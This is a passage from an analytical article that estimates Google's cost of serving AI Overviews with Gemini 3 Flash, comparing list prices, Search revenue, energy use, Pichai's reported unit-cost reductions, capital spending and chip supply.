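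### Why list prices are not Google's costs

What developers pay has to cover research, sales staff and profit as well as running the model. Google Cloud, the division that sells computing and AI models to businesses, had an operating margin of 32.9% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026). If that margin applied to Gemini 3 Flash, the $3.6 billion would correspond to a cost of about $2.4 billion. This adjustment is crude because the division also sells storage, office software and many other products. The cost of serving may be lower still, since AI Overviews don't need a sales force.

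Google's discounts suggest that the margin is large. In March 2026 it sold Gemini 3 Flash to developers at half price through its batch service, which handles requests that can wait. Unless Google lost money on those requests, running the model cost it no more than half the list price, at least on machines that might otherwise have been idle. At half price, the central case comes to $1.8 billion.

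But Google cannot wait for idle machines to generate AI Overviews. By October, it was also selling priority service for its newer Flash models at 1.8 times the standard price. Applying that multiple to Gemini 3 Flash would bring the central case to $6.5 billion. Part of the premium presumably pays for spare machines, which Google also needs to keep AI Overviews fast when many people search at once.

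List prices can also change when costs don't. In October, Google was charging $0.75 and $3.75 per million tokens for Gemini 3.8 Flash and had announced that both prices would double on 1 January 2027. The cost of running the model is unlikely to double on that date. Google also says it has reduced the cost of its AI answers since the switch, but the price of Gemini 3 Flash was the same in March as in December.

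One good argument for using list prices anyway is that a chip generating AI Overviews can't serve paying customers at the same time. In July 2026, Pichai said that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning that customers wanted more computing than it could provide. The revenue Google gives up is a real cost, even though it doesn't appear as an expense in the accounts.

The customised model makes the cost more uncertain. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google uses distillation to make Flash and Flash-Lite from its larger models. Google could use the same method to make a still smaller model that only summarises search results. Smaller models also let Google process more requests at once without making users wait longer, which further reduces the cost per answer, but running AI Overviews in small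 batches for speed would raise the cost again.

Context caching could save money too, since Google charges developers a tenth of the normal input price for cached text. If 1,000 of the 4,000 input tokens are instructions that every AI Overview shares, caching them would reduce the central case from $3.6 billion to about $3.1 billion.

The formula omits other costs, such as the cost of answers that Google seems to generate but never show. If Google discards one draft in ten, it has to generate 11% more answers than users see, which raises the central case to $4.0 billion.

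The formula also leaves out retrieval. Developers pay $14 per 1,000 Google searches that Gemini makes beyond a free allowance, or $0.014 each, almost five times the cost of the answer itself. Google runs the user's original search anyway to produce the list of links, so only the extra searches in query fan-out add to the cost of an AI Overview, and Google surely runs them for much less than it charges developers.

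### How does this compare with Search revenue?

Google can easily afford to use Gemini 3 Flash by default. Alphabet's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* lists 2025 revenue of $224.5 billion for "Google Search & other". The central estimate of the cost of serving every AI Overview with Gemini 3 Flash is 1.6% of that revenue, compared with 1.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.5% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Revenue has grown since then, which makes the shares slightly smaller. Otto's *Alphabet and Amazon earnings review and outlook* (2026) gives $63.1 billion for the last quarter of 2025, and revenue was $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Pichai reported 17% growth for the second quarter, which implies about $63 billion. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives $63.35 billion for the third quarter. The four quarters total roughly $250 billion, of which Flash would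 cost 1.4% and Pro 5.8%.

Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $139.4 billion in 2025. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash would reduce that profit by less than 1% at list prices. Replacing it with Gemini 3 Pro would cost an extra $12.1 billion, or almost 9% of the profit, which Google could have afforded but investors would have noticed.

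Dividing 2025 revenue by 5 trillion searches gives about 4.5 cents per search, whereas an AI Overview costs 0.29 cents with Flash and 1.16 cents with Pro. Google would therefore cover the cost of Flash if every 15 AI Overviews led to one extra search of average value. To cover the cost of Pro, it would need about one extra search for every four.

Google (2025) said that AI Overviews had increased usage by over 10% in large markets such as the United States and India, for the types of query that show them. About one in 11 of those searches is therefore extra, and the revenue from the extra searches would more than cover the cost of Flash but would not cover Pro. This overstates the gain, though, because it leaves out Google's other expenses, and searches with AI Overviews probably earn less than average, since Semrush found that they appear mostly for phrases on which advertisers bid little.

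Few of the ads on these pages seem to be inside the AI Overview. *Explaining AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) cites a November 2025 count that found such ads on 0.052% of 25,000 results pages. Google also shows ads above and below the AI Overview, so the page can still earn money in the usual way.

### How much energy does an answer use?

Google has not published a figure for AI Overviews. The nearest is from August 2025, when Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds. They measured this in May 2025 on machines serving real users.

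| What used the electricity | Watt-hours per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for demand | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 |

The total includes the smaller models that help route prompts and score answers. It leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and their internet connection to Google. Counting only the active AI chips in Google's most efficient data centres would have given 0.10 watt-hours, so published figures for similar prompts can differ widely depending on what researchers count.

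If every AI Overview in the central case used 0.24 watt-hours, together they would use 300 gigawatt-hours a year, or an average of 34 megawatts. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $30 million, less than 1% of the $3.6 billion estimate. Even if the energy figure were ten times too low, electricity would be less than 10% of the estimate.

The 0.24 watt-hour figure can't be applied directly to AI Overviews, partly because it is a median, and estimating total energy use requires multiplying the number of answers by the average energy per answer. Elsworth and colleagues calculated the average energy per prompt for each model in the app, ranked the models by that average, and used the figure for the model that handled the middle prompt. A minority of prompts used far more energy, so the average over all prompts was probably higher than 0.24 watt-hours.

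An AI Overview could use more energy than a short question in the app because the model may have to read thousands of tokens from web pages, and the extra searches in query fan-out also use electricity. But the answer is usually short and probably involves little reasoning, which would use less energy.

The figure was also eight months old when Google made Gemini 3 the default. Elsworth and colleagues report that energy use for the median prompt had fallen 33-fold in the year before their measurement, mostly because of changes to the models. Energy use per prompt may have kept falling before January, or a more demanding model may have raised it again.

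## What do Google's own cost figures show?

Google's AI answers became much cheaper to produce during 2025 and the first half of 2026, but the company's published figures don't show whether an AI Overview cost more or less just after the switch to Gemini 3 than just before it. The figures come from three sets of remarks Pichai made to investors. Each set gives a different measure, and none is for AI Overviews alone.

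| Date in 2026 | What became cheaper | Reported change | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | "Gemini serving unit costs" | Down 78% | "Over 2025" |
| 29 April | "Core AI responses" | Down more than 30% | "Since upgrading AI Overviews and AI Mode to Gemini 3" |
| 22 July | AI Mode responses | Lowest level so far | Since AI Mode's launch |

### The 78% fall in 2025

In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), Pichai said that Google had lowered the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025. If he was comparing the start of the year with the end, work that first cost a dollar ended up costing about 22 cents. He credited changes to the models, greater efficiency and better utilization, which means keeping machines busy more of the time.

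The period ended almost four weeks before Gemini 3 became the default in AI Overviews. Google had been using Gemini 3 in other products since November, so the new model may have affected the figure in the last few weeks of the period. Almost all of the decline must have come from older models.

Pichai did not define the unit, which could be a token, a request or something else. If the cost per token falls by 78% but each response uses three times as many tokens, the cost per response falls by only 34%. Token use could easily rise that much when a company moves to models that reason before they answer.

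The average cost per request can also fall without any model becoming cheaper to run. Suppose a large model costs 8 units per request and a small one costs 1. If the large model's share of requests drops from 50% to 10%, the average cost falls 62%, from 4.5 to 1.7. Better utilization also lowers the average, because a machine that is busy 60% of the time instead of 30% spreads its purchase price over twice as many requests.

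Google saves money in all these cases, so the 78% figure may describe its costs fairly. But it covers Gemini as a whole, and the model in AI Overviews could have become cheaper by much more or much less.

### Two readings of the 30% figure

Google tied only the April figure to the switch. According to Alphabet's transcript, Pichai credited the fall of more than 30% to "continued hardware and engineering breakthroughs". He did not say whether Google was comparing April's costs with those just before or just after the upgrade.

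The difference is large if Gemini 3 was more expensive at first. Suppose an answer cost 1.00 on the old model and 1.67 on the new one, an illustrative ratio that happens to match the difference in input prices between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. A cut of exactly 30% then gives:

| Starting point for the 30% cut | Old model | Gemini 3 just after the upgrade | Gemini 3 in April |
|---|---|---|---|
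| Just after the upgrade | 1.00 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| Just before the upgrade | 1.00 | 1.67 | 0.70 |

On the first reading, an answer in April still cost 17% more than it had on the old model, while on the second it cost 30% less.

The first reading is more natural because "since upgrading" and "continued" both suggest savings engineers made after the new model was in place. It also fits the earlier pace better. If the 78% fall was spread evenly over 2025, costs fell by about 12% a month, or 32% over three months. About three months passed between the switch in AI Overviews and the April call, so a cut of just over 30% would continue that trend.

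The second reading requires a much faster fall, from 1.67 to 0.70, or 58% in the same three months. That seems unlikely unless the new model was never much more expensive than the old one. But AI Mode complicates the comparison, because Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default there in December and had longer to reduce its cost.

The choice between the two readings matters less if the initial increase was small. A 30% cut offsets an increase of up to 43% (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43), so with any smaller increase the new model would be cheaper than the old one by April on either reading. At developers' prices, the estimated cost of an AI Overview is 49% higher with Gemini 3 Flash than with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the first reading, a 30% cut would leave the new model 4% more expensive, and a 33% cut would cancel the increase. Pichai said "more than 30%", so the new model could be slightly more expensive than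 the old one or cheaper.

Uncertainty about the old model has an even larger effect. After a 30% cut, Gemini 3 Flash would still cost 1.64 times as much if the earlier answers were split evenly between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only a quarter as much if they all came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. These ratios use list prices, not Google's own costs.

### What is a "core AI response"?

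Google has not defined the term. It presumably covers ordinary text answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, and may exclude expensive extras such as booking a restaurant or generating an interactive page. It could also exclude questions that Google routes to a larger model. If so, the figure would describe the default models fairly well but understate what Google spends on AI in Search.

The combined figure could also hide a difference between the two products. If AI Mode accounted for half of the spending and its responses became 60% cheaper, the combined cost would fall by 30% even if the cost of AI Overviews did not change. The savings could equally have come entirely from AI Overviews. Such an extreme split seems unlikely, because both products run customised Gemini models on Google's machines and probably share many savings.

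### AI Mode's lowest cost since launch

In July, Pichai said that Google had reduced the cost of AI Mode responses during the quarter to its lowest level since launch, but he gave no percentage for the reduction.

The July statement is still useful because its baseline is clearer. AI Mode ran on Gemini 2.5 for months before Gemini 3 came out, so a record low in the second quarter of 2026 means that a response cost less than it had on the older models. If Gemini 3 was more expensive at first, Google had more than offset the increase in AI Mode by then.

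Google reached its record-low cost in the same quarter that it made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default in AI Mode. Developers pay three times as much per token for that model as for Gemini 3 Flash. The record low may have come before the change on 19 May, but Pichai said Google achieved it while adding more advanced capabilities. If costs stayed low after 19 May, Google's internal costs must differ considerably from its price list, or Gemini 3.5 Flash must have handled only some of the questions.

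Lower costs in AI Mode make it more likely that AI Overviews also became cheaper than before Gemini 3. This evidence is indirect, because AI Mode gives longer answers and handles conversations, which leaves more room for savings that may not apply to a short summary.

### More searches and longer conversations

A lower cost per answer reduces Google's total spending only if growth in the number of answers doesn't cancel the savings. If the cost per answer falls by 30%, an increase of about 43% in the number of answers returns total spending to its original level.

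The number may have grown by much more than that. Similarweb estimates that the share of searches with an AI Overview rose from about 15% to 43%. If the number of searches stayed the same and each answer cost 30% less, that rise would double total spending. The rise in share and the drop in cost may not cover the same months, but the example shows how easily growth can outweigh savings.

Search volume was also growing. Pichai said in April that queries were at an all-time high, and Xinhua reported in October that their annual growth rate was the highest in five years. Google pays for each generated answer on top of the cost of an ordinary search.

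Conversations can be more expensive than single searches. In February, Pichai said that AI Mode queries were three times as long as traditional ones, and Kanchwala's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'* reports about the same ratio in October. The longer questions add little to the cost, since a few extra words are trivial beside thousands of tokens from web pages. Follow-up questions add more, and Pichai said that a significant portion of AI Mode queries led to one.

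Each follow-up needs another response, and the model may have to reread the earlier conversation. Suppose every turn adds 4,000 new input tokens and a 300-token answer, and the model rereads everything from earlier turns. The input grows from 4,000 tokens in the first turn to 8,300 in the second and 12,600 in the third. At Gemini 3 Flash's list price, the three answers cost about 1.5 cents, compared with 0.9 cents for three separate searches. Google could reduce the difference by storing the earlier input or dropping old web pages.

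On the day of the switch, Google launched a direct link from AI Overviews to AI Mode, which may have increased the number of AI Mode conversations. One AI Overview could then lead to several more responses, adding to Google's spending even as the cost per response fell.

Revenue also affects how much AI Google can afford. Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google partly attributed the latest slowdown to lower earnings from AI Mode. If people move from searches that show many ads to conversations that show few, Google can lose money on the change even if each response becomes cheaper to produce.

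### Spending on data centres and chips

Alphabet's capital spending, the money it puts into long-lasting assets such as servers and data centres, rose sharply over the same period. It spent $91.4 billion in 2025 and kept raising its plan for 2026:

| Date of plan | Planned capital spending for 2026 |
|---|---|
| February | $175–185 billion |
| April | $180–190 billion |
| July | $195–205 billion |

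The April increase covered investment related to Intersect, a data centre and energy company that Alphabet had just bought. SiliconANGLE (2026) links the July plan to growing demand for AI computing. By the end of September, Alphabet had spent about $132 billion. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that Alphabet would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the last quarter to meet its plan.

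Alphabet's capital spending has begun to exceed the cash that its business generates. In the third quarter, capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121% of operating cash flow. Alphabet also issued $28.7 billion of debt and $12.4 billion of shares that quarter.

The planned total covers more than AI Overviews. Anat Ashkenazi, Alphabet's chief financial officer, said in February that the money would pay for computing to develop new models, improve Google's own services and advertising, and meet demand from Cloud customers, with some going to Alphabet's other businesses. She did not say how much would go to Search. The outside estimate for serving AI Overviews with Gemini 3 Flash, $3.6 billion a year, is less than 2% of the planned total. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the planned total includes servers that last for several years.

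Unit costs can also fall while capital spending rises. Companies spread the price of a server over its useful life as a yearly expense called depreciation. Alphabet's depreciation rose 38% in 2025, to $21.1 billion, while Google reported its 78% fall in the unit cost of serving Gemini. If the machines handle many more requests, the cost of each request can fall even as the total expense rises. Pichai did not say whether his unit costs include depreciation and buildings or only the direct cost of running the machines.

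New chips should reduce costs further. Pichai reported that the TPU 8i serving chip delivers 80% more performance per dollar. If that gain applies to Google's own costs, the same work becomes about 44% cheaper (1 − 1/1.8). Moving a third of AI answers from the previous generation of chips to the new one would then reduce the average cost per AI answer by about 15%.

Google introduced the TPU 8i only a week before the April call, so the chip probably contributed little to the 30% reduction. The "hardware breakthroughs" that Pichai mentioned more likely involved earlier chips, such as the seventh-generation Ironwood, though Google may have been using the TPU 8i internally before announcing it.

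### Who gets the scarce chips?

In 2026, demand for Google's chips exceeded supply. When an analyst asked in April how the company allocated them, Pichai said it starts with what Google DeepMind needs to develop new models, then makes long-range plans for Search, YouTube and Cloud by comparing expected returns on investment. He added that Cloud revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand.

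AI Overviews are large enough to matter in this competition. The outside estimate assumes 1.25 trillion answers a year and 4,300 tokens per answer, or about 10 billion tokens a minute. Google's customers were processing roughly that many through direct access to its models when Pichai spoke in February, and about 22 billion a minute by July. Customers may use larger models on average, so processing the same number of tokens for them may take more chips.

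The shortage continued through the summer. CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026) quotes Ashkenazi saying in July that Google planned to rent more computing from other companies in the third quarter, and that this would put some pressure on profit margins. The article also reports a deal to rent chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. But it gives Cloud's revenue growth as 64%, while Google reported 82%, so the rental price should be checked against another source.

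This shortage gives Google a strong reason to make AI Overviews cheaper to run, even though Search is very profitable. It also supports the view that the new default was Flash, because using Pro for everyone would have taken up far more of the capacity Google could otherwise sell.

Pichai's other remarks in April fit this view. He said Google considers both capability and cost so it can serve users at scale, and uses the most powerful models for the most demanding queries. He also expected some people to want the most powerful model, and said subscriptions, including in Search, were a way to provide it. He was describing Google's general approach and did not connect it to the January switch.

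### Did falling costs make the new default affordable?

The best argument that lower costs helped make the switch possible is how far they fell beforehand. If the cost of running the model in AI Overviews fell by the 78% average, an answer that cost 1.00 at the start of 2025 cost 0.22 by the end. Even if Gemini 3 then cost 1.67 times as much, the answer would cost 0.37, or 63% less than Google had been paying a year earlier. The record low in AI Mode suggests that Google kept finding savings after the switch.

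The argument against relying on these figures is that Google chose what to disclose and changed the measure each time. A company can report whichever measure improved most, and investors cannot tell how the others changed. The 78% and 30% cuts don't combine into a total fall of 85% (1 − 0.22 × 0.70), because the first covers Gemini in general and the second covers certain responses in Search. The periods may also overlap, depending on which baseline Google used in April.

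Falling costs probably made the decision easier, and by July an AI Overview more likely than not cost Google less than it had before the switch. But the figures cannot show that Google needed these savings to change the default. The estimated extra cost of moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 Flash was under 1% of Google Services' operating profit, so Google could have afforded the change without them. The savings may have mattered more for capacity, since Google could not immediately get enough chips just by spending more.

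To settle the question, Google would have to publish the average cost of an AI Overview in the weeks before and after 27 January, calculated the same way and including the cost of the machines. A comparable figure for April would also show which reading of the 30% cut is correct.
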